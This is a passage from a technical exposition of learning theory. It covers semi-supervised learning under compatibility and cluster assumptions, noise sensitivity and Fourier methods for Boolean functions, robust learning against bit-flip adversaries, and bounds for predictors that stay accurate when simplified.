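where H_χ(ε) is the reduced class, the set of rules whose unlabelled error rate is at most ε. The size of the full class now affects only the number of unlabelled examples.

In a document version of one of Balcan's examples, a document is positive if it contains any word from a hidden list, and no document mixes words on the list with words off it. The learner can therefore draw a graph connecting words that appear in the same document, and each connected group will be entirely on the list or entirely off it. With 10,000 words in 100 groups, 2^100 possible lists remain out of 2^10,000. At ε = δ = 0.05, the bound on labelled documents falls from about 138,700 to 1,460, but the learner needs about 138,700 unlabelled documents to find the groups. If every document contained a single word, there would be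 10,000 groups and the bound would not fall.

For an infinite class, the relevant count is the number of ways the compatible rules can label the sample. Suppose the inputs form two well-separated round clusters. The linear classifiers that avoid both clusters have the same VC dimension as linear classifiers in general, but they can label a large sample in only four ways, since each cluster is all positive or all negative. On the order of 1/ε labels are then enough, without the factor of 1/γ² in the bound that uses the margin alone.

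A compatible rule that fits the labels can still mislabel many inputs. Balcan describes a graph in which each input is a node and a rule is more compatible the fewer edges it cuts. Suppose the graph has two groups of 500 nodes, with every pair inside a group connected and 12,500 edges between the groups. The target labels one group positive and the other negative, so it cuts only the edges between them. Ten nodes labeled at random will include about five positives. If there are five, the rule that labels only those five nodes positive fits all ten labels and cuts only about 2,600 edges, but it mislabels 495 of the 1,000 nodes.

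The learner can avoid this problem by grouping similar rules before looking at any labels. In this graph, every rule that cuts fewer edges than the target is close to one of four rules: all positive, all negative, the target, or its opposite. The bad rule differs from "all negative" on five nodes, so the learner represents both by "all negative" and discards it after the first positive label. The learner needs only a few labels to choose among the four.

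A complicated compatibility notion can also make learning harder. For infinite classes, the number of unlabelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of compatibility scores, which can be much higher than the VC dimension of H. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, but a score that depends on an intricate relation between the threshold and the input could require very many unlabelled examples. With too few, bad rules can look compatible by chance and the target can look incompatible.

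Many practical methods minimise the labelled error rate plus λ times the unlabelled error rate. Balcan shows how this can fail. Suppose one rule has a labelled error of 50% and an unlabelled error of zero, and a second has 10% and 50%. All the others have an unlabelled error of 60%, and some of them fit the labels perfectly by chance. The second rule is the sensible choice. But its sum is lower than the first rule's only if λ is below 0.8, and lower than the overfitted rules' only if λ is above 1, so no weight selects it.

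### When the cluster assumption is false

If the target cuts through a cluster, more labels may not help a learner that gives each cluster a single label. Suppose one cluster contains 20% of the inputs and the true boundary splits it in half. The learner will be wrong on at least 10% of all inputs, however many labels it collects. A learner that ignored the clusters could eventually do better. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) proved a general version in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*. If some rule in H differs from every compatible rule on more than a share ε of the inputs, a learner restricted to compatible rules has an error above ε whenever that rule is the target.

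The assumption can also fail less obviously, when each class forms a single cluster but the best boundary is not in the emptiest region between them. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of two equally common, normally distributed classes on a line, one centred at 0 with standard deviation 1 and the other at 4 with standard deviation 2. The best threshold is at about 1.66, but the density of the inputs between the centres is lowest at about 2.36. These thresholds misclassify about 8.5% and 10.7% of all inputs, respectively. The paper reports the errors as 0.17 and 0.21 because it adds the error rates of the two classes. In another of their examples, both classes have standard deviation 1 and their centres are 2 apart. The combined density then has only one peak, and the best threshold is exactly at that peak, so a search for gaps would not find it.

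A learner can guard against a wrong assumption about compatibility with few extra labels. Suppose it ranks all the rules in advance, from most to least plausible, and returns the first one that fits the labels. The number of labels it needs grows with the logarithm of the target's position in the ranking. Ranking the rules by compatibility instead moves a compatible target up and an incompatible one down. Balcan interleaves the two rankings, taking a rule from each in turn. The target's position is then at most about twice its position in the better ranking, which adds at most (ln 2)/ε to the bound, or about 14 labels at ε = 0.05. This works for any notion of compatibility, but the learner must keep incompatible rules on its list.

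### Unlabelled data without an assumption about labels

Clear clusters help a learner only if something connects them to the labels. Ben-David and colleagues compared ordinary learners with learners that know the input distribution exactly, which is better than having any number of unlabelled examples. For thresholds on a line, the simple learner described earlier needs 59 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. A learner that knows the distribution needs 36, because it can put its threshold at the point that divides the probability in the gap between the two labels in its sample in half. For a smooth distribution, the advantage approaches a factor of two as δ shrinks and cannot be much larger.

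Stretching some parts of the line and compressing others can make any smooth distribution uniform, and a threshold is still a threshold afterwards. So if the target can be any threshold, all smooth distributions are equally hard for a learner that knows them. The earlier example with no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 needed only six labels because the target was insensitive to shifts, which ruled out every threshold inside a cluster.

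Ben-David and colleagues argue that, even under a strong cluster assumption, knowing the clusters reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of d, the number of dimensions. With k clusters and noisy labels, a learner that knows the clusters needs on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels. An ordinary learner can divide the space into k cells, each containing the points closest to one of k centres, and needs on the order of (kd + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels. This comparison holds only if such cells can separate the clusters. The boundary between two cells is flat, so two cells cannot separate interlocking crescents.

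Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, for any class, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) came close to confirming this for a fixed class. If the class contains both the rule that labels every input positive and the rule that labels every input negative, the factor is at most of order ln|H| for a finite class H, and of order d log(1/ε) for a class of VC dimension d. Both results allow the learner that does not know the distribution twice the error of the one that does.

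They also proved that no single constant works for all classes. In their example, inputs are strings of n bits and the label is a copy of one bit, but the learner doesn't know which. A few bits are often 1 and most are rarely 1, in an unknown order. Unlabelled strings reveal which bits are often 1, and the learner can treat the rest as always 0. The number of candidates left, and therefore the number of labels needed, depends on ε but not on n. With a fixed number of labels, an ordinary learner's error approaches 50% as n grows, because more and more bits match the labels by coincidence. The gap grows slowly, though, since the VC dimension of this class is about log₂ n, which is only 19 for a million bits. Göpfert and colleagues report a later result that, for every ordinary learner, some distributions produce a gap of the order of the VC dimension.

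Göpfert and colleagues wanted unlabelled data to make the error fall at a faster rate as labels accumulate, not just to improve it by a constant factor. They limited the number of unlabelled examples to some fixed function of the number of labelled ones. Under this restriction, unlabelled data cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable, because an ordinary learner with ℓ + u labelled examples can ignore u of the labels and do whatever a learner with ℓ labelled and u unlabelled examples can. By the same argument, if the error falls as a power of ℓ, the number of unlabelled examples must grow faster than ℓ to improve the rate. Without a fixed limit, unlabelled data can make an unlearnable problem learnable, as in an example from Darnstädt and colleagues where no number of labels is enough for an ordinary learner.

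How the labels depend on the inputs then determines whether the rate improves. Consider a problem with only two possible inputs, where the more common one should get label 1. Counting unlabelled inputs can show which is more common, but if the frequencies are 50.1% and 49.9%, this takes on the order of a million inputs, and for any fixed number of inputs, some frequencies are too close to tell apart. If a wrong guess adds just as much error when the frequencies are close, the worst-case error still falls only as 1/√ℓ. Göpfert and colleagues made the labels noisier as the frequencies get closer, so that a wrong guess adds little error when it is hard to avoid. The error then falls at least as fast as 1/√(ℓ + u), which is roughly 1/ℓ when u = ℓ². Fixing a minimum difference between the frequencies in advance also helps, much as a known minimum gap makes clusters easier to find.

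These limits apply to standard error. For robust error, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the learner must succeed on every robustly realisable distribution.

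## Boolean functions whose inputs suffer bit flips

A Boolean function gives each string of n bits one of two labels. The smallest possible change to a string is to flip one bit, which makes it easy to compare random flips with flips that an adversary chooses. We write both the labels and the bits as +1 and −1, and assume for now that all 2^n strings are equally likely.

Noise sensitivity measures the effect of random flips. Draw a string x, flip each of its bits independently with probability p, and call the result y. The noise sensitivity of a function f is

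NS_p(f) = P[f(x) ≠ f(y)]

At p = 0.01, a function that copies a single bit (a dictator) has a noise sensitivity of 1%. The majority vote of many bits has about 6.4%, and the parity of 100 bits has 43%. The ranking changes if an adversary chooses which bits to flip. One flip is then enough to change the label of any string under the dictator or the parity, but changing the majority of 1,001 bits takes about 13 flips on average.

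### From low noise sensitivity to a learning algorithm

With bits written as ±1, the parity of a set S of bits is just their product, χ_S(x). Every Boolean function is a sum of such parities in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x)

The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f, and the degree of a term is the number of bits in S. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so each square is the share of the function's weight on that parity. For example, the majority of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃, so three quarters of its weight is on degree 1 and one quarter is on degree 3.

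Random flips affect the high-degree terms most. A parity of k bits keeps its value only if an even number of them flip, and the average product of its values before and after the noise is (1 − 2p)^k. Adding up the terms gives the formula that Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2002), in *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces*, use:

NS_p(f) = ½ − ½ Σ (1 − 2p)^|S| f̂(S)²

For terms of degree 1/p or more, (1 − 2p)^|S| is at most e^(−2), or about 0.135. Each such term contributes at least 0.43 times its weight to the noise sensitivity, so the total weight at those degrees is at most 2.32 · NS_p(f). A function whose output rarely changes under random noise is therefore close to a low-degree polynomial.

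The low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan introduced in 1989, learns such functions. Each coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all strings, so the learner can estimate it by averaging the same product over its labelled examples. It does this for every set of at most d bits, adds up the estimated terms and predicts the sign of the total. With m examples, each estimate has an expected squared error of at most 1/m. If there are N coefficients to estimate, the predictor's expected error is at most

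(weight of f above degree d) + N/m

because a wrong sign means that the estimated sum is at least 1 away from the true label. For fixed d, N grows as n^d, and so do the number of examples and the running time, give or take small factors. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) puts the number of examples for a function of degree d at order n^d log n.

### Stable half-spaces

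When each input bit flips with probability p, a half-space over n bits has noise sensitivity of at most 8.54√p, regardless of n and the half-space's weights. From this, Klivans and colleagues deduced that at most a fraction ε of its Fourier weight lies above degree (20/ε)², so the low-degree algorithm can learn it from n^O(1/ε²) examples. The constant 20 is loose, but the dependence on ε is right. For the majority function on enough bits, more than 5% of the Fourier weight lies above degree 100, and 1,000 bits have about 10^140 parities of degree 100 or less.

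Half-spaces can be learned from far fewer examples than that. Half-spaces over 1,000 bits have VC dimension 1,001, so about 20,000 examples are enough for an error of 5%, ignoring constants. Linear programming can find, in polynomial time, a half-space that fits them. Noise stability therefore doesn't reduce the examples or time needed to learn a single half-space with correct labels.

Low noise sensitivity does save computation time when the target combines several half-spaces. Flips can change the label of a function of k half-spaces only if they change the output of at least one, so its noise sensitivity at flip probability p is at most 8.54k√p. The low-degree algorithm then runs in time n^O(k²/ε²), which is polynomial in n when k and the error ε are fixed. Before this result, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm even for the intersection of two arbitrary half-spaces under the uniform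 distribution. The obstacle was computation, since on the order of n/ε labels are enough for two half-spaces if the learner has unlimited computation.

For normally distributed inputs, the corresponding measure is the Gaussian surface area of the target's boundary. *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area* (Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2008) gives a running time of n^O(S²) for learning sets of surface area at most S, and shows that any learner needs at least 2^Ω(S²) labeled examples to reach a fixed accuracy on all such sets. Allowing a larger surface area therefore increases the number of labels needed, although this lower bound does not grow with n.

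### Parity

The earlier parity example was easy because the learner knew which bits determined the label. Suppose instead that the label is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, so there are 2^n candidates. Flipping any bit in the subset changes the label of every string. If the subset contains 500 of 1,000 bits, random noise at a rate of 1% makes the new label almost independent of the old one. All the Fourier weight is on one coefficient of degree 500, so the low-degree algorithm does not help.

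Yet parity needs very few labels. With the bits written as 0 and 1, each labelled example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns, with one unknown per bit for whether that bit belongs to the subset. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in polynomial time, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. For n = 1,000, 1,010 random labelled strings determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and the learner then makes no errors.

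Parities are easy to identify because any two disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The number of labels needed depends on how much the candidates differ from one another, not on how often a single candidate changes its answer between neighbouring strings.

Noise in the labels increases the computation needed to learn a parity much more than it increases the number of examples needed. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. An information-theoretic calculation suggests that about 2,100 examples are still enough to identify the right parity of 1,000 bits, if the learner can compare all 2^1,000 candidates. But Gaussian elimination no longer works, because about a tenth of the equations are false and there is no way to know in advance which ones. Servedio gives 2^O(n/log n) as the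 best known running time for n bits and reports a common belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists the problem as open.

The low-degree algorithm tolerates noisy labels much better. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the estimated coefficients are on average 0.8 times their true values, and a moderately larger sample compensates for that. The algorithm is a statistical query algorithm, and Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn parities. So when labels are noisy, stability can determine whether any known efficient algorithm solves the problem.

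### Low sensitivity at every input

A stricter kind of insensitivity does reduce the number of labels needed. The sensitivity of f at a string x is the number of bits whose flip would change f(x), and the sensitivity s of f is the largest such number over all strings. A dictator has s = 1 and the parity of n bits has s = n. The majority of 1,001 bits has s = 501, because when the bits split 501 to 500, flipping any one of the 501 changes the outcome. Averaged over all strings, however, only about 25 bits can change the outcome, so majority is fairly stable under random noise despite its high sensitivity.

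Low sensitivity guarantees noise stability. In *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015) showed that if a function has sensitivity s, random flips at rate p change the label of any given string with probability below 2ps. This is because the chosen bits can be flipped one at a time in random order. At each step, at most s of the remaining bits could change the label, so the next bit flipped is unlikely to be one of them.

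Simon proved in 1982 that a function of sensitivity s depends on at most s·4^s bits, no matter how large n is. Write K for this number. To specify such a function, it is enough to name K of the n bits and then give a function on those K bits. The number of possible functions is therefore at most

n^K × (number of functions of sensitivity s on K bits)

Taking logarithms gives K ln n plus a term that depends only on s. By the finite-class bound, O(log n) labels suffice when s is fixed.

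The term that depends on s can be very large. For s = 2, K is 32, and there are 2^(2^32) Boolean functions on 32 bits. Gopalan and colleagues found a much smaller count by showing that the values of f on all strings within 2s flips of any one string determine f everywhere. For example, a learner that knows the label of every string with at most 2s ones can work out the rest. A string with 2s + 1 ones has 2s + 1 neighbours with one fewer, and its label must match the majority of theirs, because otherwise at least s + 1 single-bit flips would change it. The same rule then gives the labels of strings with 2s + 2 ones, and so on up to n.

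With s = 2 and 32 bits, 41,449 strings have at most four ones, so there are at most 2^41,449 functions of those bits. At ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound is about 577,000 examples for n = 1,000 and 582,000 for n = 1,000,000, an increase of less than 1%. The bound holds for every distribution of strings because sensitivity is a worst-case property.

Without a limit on sensitivity, the class contains every labelling of the 2^n strings, and learning it takes on the order of 2^n examples, so the limit does reduce the number of examples needed. Even with a limit of s, this number must grow at least exponentially with s, because the functions of a fixed set of s bits all have sensitivity at most s and can label 2^s strings in every possible way. It must also grow with log n, since m labels can distinguish at most 2^m of the n dictators.

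### Finding the relevant bits

Finding the relevant bits can take a lot of computation even when few labels are needed. There are about 10^60 ways to choose 32 bits out of 1,000. For functions that depend on k unknown bits out of n, known as k-juntas, *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) reports that learning from uniformly random strings on an ordinary computer takes time of about n^(0.6k) without label noise and n^(0.8k) with it. At k = 32 and n = 1,000, n^(0.6k) is more than 10^57.

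Low sensitivity makes the search much easier because of a theorem in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019). The theorem concerns the n-dimensional cube, whose corners are the n-bit strings and whose edges join strings that differ in one bit. A set of half the corners can contain no two neighbours, as the set of all strings with an even number of ones does. Huang proved that any set of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. *Majorana fermions and the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2019) notes that this bound is the best possible when n is a perfect square.

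An equivalence due to Gotsman and Linial, recounted in *On Induced Subgraphs of the Hamming Graph* (Dong, 2019), links Huang's theorem to sensitivity. Suppose f has degree n, the highest possible, and let g be f multiplied by the parity of all n bits. The average of g is the top coefficient of f, which is not zero, so g takes one of its two values on more than half of the corners. By Huang's theorem, one of those corners has at least √n neighbours with the same value of g. Parity changes along every edge, so f must change along the edges to these neighbours, and its sensitivity is at least √n. Applying the argument to the bits in a highest-degree term shows that any function of sensitivity s has degree at most s².

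A function of sensitivity 2 is therefore a sum of parities of at most four bits. For n = 1,000, the low-degree algorithm must estimate about 42 billion coefficients, far fewer than 10^60 possibilities. Noise stability alone would show only that 95% of the weight lies below about degree 186.

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili modified the algorithm to keep only the coefficients whose estimates are large, and showed that for a fixed degree, the number of random examples it needs grows as log n. Their bound depends on the constants in an inequality of Bohnenblust and Hille, and *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust--Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (2026) proved that these constants grow at most polynomially with the degree. On uniformly random strings, targets of fixed low sensitivity can therefore be learned with few labels and little computation.

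### Two definitions of robust error

The results above concern standard error. Now suppose an adversary can flip up to ρ bits of each fresh input, so that U(x) contains every string within ρ flips of x. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare the two definitions of robust error from the first section. The prediction h(z) on an altered string z counts as an error under the constant-in-the-ball definition if it differs from the original label c(x), and under the exact-in-the-ball definition if it differs from c(z), the label of the altered string.

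A hypothesis can have zero error under one definition and 100% error under the other. Suppose the only strings that occur are 000 and 111, the target function is the first bit, and the adversary can flip one bit. The majority of the three bits stays the same after any single flip, so its constant-in-the-ball error is zero. But flipping the first bit changes the target's label and not the majority, so the majority's exact-in-the-ball error is 100%. The target itself has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100% and an exact-in-the-ball error of zero.

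The appropriate definition depends on whether a flip is a transmission error, which leaves the right answer unchanged, or creates a different case, for which the right answer is the new string's label. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, partly because, as the adversary's budget grows, the constant one eventually requires the predictor to give every string the same label. But the constant definition is easier to check, since it uses only the label of x and the predictor's answers, while the exact definition also requires the target's labels on strings that may never occur in the data.

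Parity shows how much the choice of definition matters. On uniformly random strings, about n examples identify the target, which has no exact-in-the-ball error however many bits the adversary flips. Under the constant definition, the true parity has a robust error of 100% against a single flip, and no predictor can get below 50%. This is because flipping one fixed relevant bit pairs each string with another that has the opposite label. The adversary can turn either string into the other, so whatever label a predictor gives one of them is wrong for one of the pair. The same argument applies to a dictator, although its sensitivity is only 1, because low sensitivity limits how many bits can change the label, and an adversary may need only one.

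### One flip is enough when the distribution can be anything

As noted in the first section, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable under the exact definition if the learner must cope with every distribution. On bit strings, a single flip is enough to show this. Suppose the first two bits are always equal, and the target copies either the first bit or the second. The two possible targets give the same labels, so no amount of data lets the learner tell them apart. If an adversary flips one of the two bits, the targets disagree on the resulting string, and any predictor must be wrong there for one of them. The predictor's robust errors for the two targets therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, even though the predictor's standard error can be zero.

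Gourdeau and colleagues generalised this argument using distributions where two candidate functions look the same on any sample of polynomial size. It applies to every class except those with a single function, or with two functions that disagree on every string, such as a known parity and its opposite. Under the constant definition, there are positive results for general classes, in which the learner aims to come close to the lowest robust error of any rule in the class.

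### Conjunctions and the log n threshold

Restricting the distribution helps only partly. A monotone conjunction labels a string 1 if every bit in some set is 1, and 0 otherwise. If two conjunctions use separate sets of 20 bits, a uniformly random string satisfies each with probability about one in a million. A sample of 100,000 such strings has an 83% chance of containing none that satisfies either conjunction, in which case every label is 0 whichever is the target.

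In about 59% of strings, at least 10 of the second conjunction's 20 bits equal 1, so the adversary can set the rest to 1 with at most 10 flips. The altered string satisfies the second conjunction but almost never the first, and where the two disagree, any prediction is wrong for one of them. If the target is equally likely to be either conjunction, the learner's average robust error is at least 29% whenever the sample contains only examples labeled 0.

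Longer conjunctions and larger budgets make this worse. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives a lower bound proportional to 2^ρ on the number of examples, so the bound doubles with every extra flip. With a budget of ρ = log₂ n, the bound is proportional to n, which is polynomial, but if the budget grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough. Every conjunction is also a half-space, so the bound applies to half-spaces too.

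Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn conjunctions robustly against an adversary who can flip up to about log n bits. This holds for the uniform distribution and for any other in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. Random strings satisfy a short conjunction often enough for the learner to identify it exactly. If the conjunction is very long, always predicting 0 is safe because the adversary can almost never make a random string satisfy it. For example, fewer than two in 10^17 uniformly random strings are within 10 flips of satisfying a conjunction of 100 bits.

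*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) extends the log n result to decision lists (chains of if–then rules that each test a fixed number of bits) but leaves the question open for half-spaces. Parities and majorities of unknown subsets of bits have no such threshold on uniformly random strings, because a polynomial number of examples is enough to identify them exactly.

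Under the constant definition, the 20-bit conjunction would have been trivial. A predictor that always outputs 0 is unaffected by flips and is wrong on about one string in a million, so it achieves a tiny robust error without any data. The true conjunction has a much larger robust error, because 10 flips can change its answer on 59% of strings.

Low sensitivity does help under the exact definition. The lower bound relies on conjunctions whose length grows faster than log n, and a conjunction's sensitivity equals its length, so the bound does not cover functions of low sensitivity. Gopalan and colleagues showed that two different functions of sensitivity s disagree on at least a 4^(−s) fraction of all strings. At s = 2 that is 6.25%, so a learner that returns a function of sensitivity 2 with an error of 5% or less must have found the target itself. If the strings are uniformly random, the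 577,000 examples that guarantee a standard error rate of at most 5% on 1,000 bits therefore also guarantee zero exact-in-the-ball error, and robustness requires no extra labels.

The predictor doesn't have to belong to the class. If its standard error is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with s, taking repeated majority votes over its answers on nearby strings recovers the target's label at any given string with high probability. This requires more computation but no new labels.

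### Asking about nearby strings

A learner that can ask for the label of any string can identify a monotone conjunction with n questions. It starts from the string of all ones, which satisfies every monotone conjunction, and switches off one bit at a time to see which bits matter. Questions about strings near the training examples are much less useful. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves that the learner needs a number of such questions that grows exponentially with ρ, even when the training examples are uniformly random strings.

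With a more powerful kind of question, the learner proposes a predictor and asks whether it agrees with the target everywhere within λ flips of a training example. If it does not, the learner receives a string on which the two differ. When λ is smaller than ρ, the adversary can still reach strings that the learner cannot check, and robust learning for every distribution remains impossible for conjunctions and any larger class. Such learning becomes possible for many classes when λ equals ρ.

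For conjunctions, the learner can begin by requiring all n bits to be 1. Each counterexample is a string that satisfies the target but not the current guess, so the learner can drop the requirement for every bit that is 0 in it. This removes at least one requirement each time, so there can be at most n counterexamples. Limits on the number of mistakes, like the one for the perceptron, also bound the number of questions for other classes. Half-spaces with real-valued inputs have no such limit unless the adversary can specify its perturbations only to a fixed precision.

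Robustness can make learning computationally harder even when examples are plentiful. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* starts from any class that is hard to learn, repeats each bit of the input several times and appends the correct label as a final bit. A standard learner can copy the final bit, but an adversary can flip it, so a robust learner must solve the original hard problem under either definition of robust error. The finite-class bound for the original class, multiplied by a constant, still gives a sufficient number of examples.

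## Predictors that survive being simplified

Bit flips and shifts alter the input, but a learner can instead replace the predictor with a cruder one. Engineers do this to fit neural networks onto phones and other small devices, by rounding the weights, deleting some of them or factoring large tables of weights into smaller ones. The simplified network often classifies about as accurately as the original. BinaryConnect, an extreme case, restricts every weight to +1 or −1.

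Turner and Kabán suspected that this success reflects a general property of learning, not just of neural networks. A learner may need fewer labels to find a complicated rule if a simpler one gives nearly the same answers. Their results apply to any PAC-learnable class of predictors and any fixed method of simplifying them.

### What simplification can cost

The first section introduced the approximation operator A, which turns each predictor f in H into a simpler one, Af, and the approximation sensitivity of f, the average change in its output:

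D_A(f) = E|f(x) − Af(x)|

If the outputs are 0 and 1, this is the share of inputs whose label changes. The simplified predictors form a class H_A, which need not be a subset of H. For instance, H might contain every neural network of a certain shape, and A might keep only the sign of each weight.

Turner and Kabán measure error with a loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and 1, and err(f) is its average. They assume the loss is Lipschitz with constant ρ, so changing the output by some amount changes the loss by at most ρ times that amount. If the loss counts mistakes, ρ is 1 for outputs of 0 and 1, and ½ for outputs of −1 and +1, because switching between −1 and +1 changes the output by 2.

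Their key lemma says that the errors of f and Af differ by at most ρ · D_A(f). The proof takes one line:

|err(f) − err(Af)| ≤ E|ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(Af(x), y)| ≤ ρ · E|f(x) − Af(x)| = ρ · D_A(f)

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average but not in an average of absolute values. The second is the Lipschitz property.

In the first section's example, rounding a threshold from 0.52 to 0.5 changed the label of one input in fifty. The two thresholds' error rates can therefore differ by at most two percentage points, whatever the true labels are. The difference may be much smaller. For example, if f is wrong on 5% of inputs and Af is wrong on a different 5%, they disagree on 10% of inputs but are equally accurate.

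In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) used the same idea to certify already-trained networks. They counted how often two predictors disagreed on unlabelled inputs and calculated the highest disagreement rate consistent with the count. If two predictors agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, for example, their error rates differ by less than half a percentage point, with 99% confidence. For two language models that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, they certified that versions with 4-bit weights had error rates within about two percentage points of the originals. This doesn't show that either version is accurate, and even the 4-bit models were too large to get a useful error bound based on their size.

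### Discarding sensitive predictors

Suppose that the target has sensitivity of at most t. If the learner knew which predictors belonged to Hₜ, the low-sensitivity part of H, it could choose the one that best fits its m labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error would be at most

err(fₜ) + 2ρR(Hₜ) + 4√(ln(3/δ)/(2m))

where fₜ is the best predictor in Hₜ and R is the Rademacher complexity. Searching all of H would put R(H) in place of R(Hₜ), and R(H) is at least as large.

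The learner doesn't know Hₜ, because sensitivity depends on the unknown input distribution. Turner and Kabán therefore estimate every predictor's sensitivity from a separate unlabelled sample. Sensitivity takes the place of the unlabelled error rate in Balcan and Blum's framework. If no estimate is off by more than ε_u, the target is among the predictors whose estimated sensitivity is at most t + ε_u, so the learner can discard the rest.

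It doesn't need to know t either. Before seeing any data, it fixes an increasing list of thresholds t₁, t₂ and so on, and gives each a weight wₖ, such as 2^(−k), so that the weights add up to at most 1. It then chooses the predictor that minimises

training error + 2ρR(Ĥₖ) + 3√(ln(1/wₖ)/(2m))

where tₖ is the lowest threshold that the predictor meets, allowing for ε_u, and Ĥₖ is the set of all predictors that meet it. A sensitive predictor belongs to a richer set, so it has to fit the labels better to be chosen. Searching over thresholds adds 4√(ln(1/wₖ)/(2m)) to the guarantee. If the target meets the fifth threshold, this is 5.3 percentage points with 10,000 labels and 0.5 with a million.

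The number of labels this saves depends on the other predictors in the class H. According to Turner and Kabán, the reduced class is small if the target is insensitive and most predictors in H are sensitive. In their first example, a wide gap separates two dense classes of data. Simplifying a predictor shifts its boundary slightly, so the learner can discard nearly all the boundaries that cut through dense regions, just as it can when the target is insensitive to shifts of the inputs.

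If the best predictor in H is sensitive, this method will still find it, given enough labels. But the method is hard to use. The unlabelled sample must be independent of the labelled one, and the learner has to calculate the Rademacher complexity of each reduced class, which is usually computationally hard.

### Training the simplified predictor

Turner and Kabán's second method avoids both difficulties. The learner chooses the predictor f in H that minimises

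(training error of Af) + ρ · (estimated sensitivity of f)

By the lemma, err(Af) + ρ · D_A(f) is at least as large as err(f), and it is obviously at least as large as err(Af). Making the sum small therefore makes both predictors accurate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen predictor and its simplified version both have error of at most

min over t of [err(fₜ) + 2ρt] + 2ρR(H_A) + (4 + ρ)√(ln(16/δ)/(2m)) + ρε_u

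The minimum compares the learner with the best predictor fₜ at each level of sensitivity t and adds a penalty of 2ρt. Half of the penalty comes from simplifying fₜ, which can raise its error by ρt, and the other half comes from the learner's objective, which includes ρ times the sensitivity. Because the minimum is taken over t, nobody has to choose t.

The saving in labels comes from the next term, 2ρR(H_A). The learner uses labels only to score simplified predictors, so its risk of overfitting depends on the richness of H_A rather than H. The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample. With ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, it adds 8.5 percentage points. The last term, ρε_u, covers errors in the sensitivity estimates. More unlabelled inputs reduce it, and the learner can reuse the inputs of its labelled examples for these estimates.

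One limitation of the method is that the penalty of 2ρt doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. Suppose ρ = 1 and H contains two predictors, one with 2% error and 10% sensitivity, the other with 5% error and 1% sensitivity. With unlimited data, the learner's objective is at least 10% for the more accurate predictor because of its sensitivity alone. For the other, it is at most 7%, since simplification raises the error from 5% to at most 6%. The learner will therefore always end up with an error of 5%, whereas the method that discards sensitive predictors would eventually find the one with 2%.

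Someone who cares mainly about the simplified predictor can replace ρ in the objective with another weight, λ. Balcan's example in an earlier section showed that such a weighted sum can fail for every λ, partly because some rules in a rich class fit the labels by chance. This is less of a problem here because few simplified predictors can fit by chance if H_A is small. Turner and Kabán prove that for any λ fixed in advance, the simplified predictor does nearly as well as if the learner had minimised its training error under a strict limit on sensitivity.

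Neural Projections, a method for training networks to run on phones, already used a similar objective. It minimises the errors of a full network and a small network, plus a penalty for disagreement between them. Turner and Kabán's guarantee doesn't apply to it, because the small network has its own adjustable weights, whereas Af is fixed once the learner has chosen f. They suggest that the similarity may still help to explain why the method works so well.

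### How much unlabelled data this takes

Estimating the sensitivity of a single 0/1 predictor to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 18,400 unlabelled inputs. But the learner compares all the predictors in H, so its estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. How many inputs this takes depends on the sensitivity class, which contains the function |f(x) − Af(x)| for every f in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate from m inputs is within

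2R(sensitivity class) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

of the true value, where C is the largest change in output that simplification can cause.

The Rademacher complexity of the sensitivity class is at most R(H) + R(H_A), and can be that large. For example, if A mapped every 0/1 predictor to the constant 0, the sensitivity class would be H itself. In the worst case, then, a more complex H still requires more data, but the extra data can be unlabelled.

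Turner and Kabán looked for structure that would reduce this complexity. For a sample of m inputs, each predictor has a list of how much simplification changes its output at each input. Suppose m is 10,000 and simplification changes at most 20 labels for every predictor in H. Each list can then contribute at most 20 to the sum in the definition of Rademacher complexity, whatever the coin tosses, so the complexity is at most 20/10,000, or 0.002. The 20 inputs can be different for every predictor, and the number of different lists doesn't matter. The paper's version of this near-sparse case also allows tiny changes at many other inputs.

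The lists may instead form clusters. If there are N clusters, each around a central list, the complexity is at most

(largest spread within a cluster)/m + (length of the longest central list) · √(2 ln N)/m

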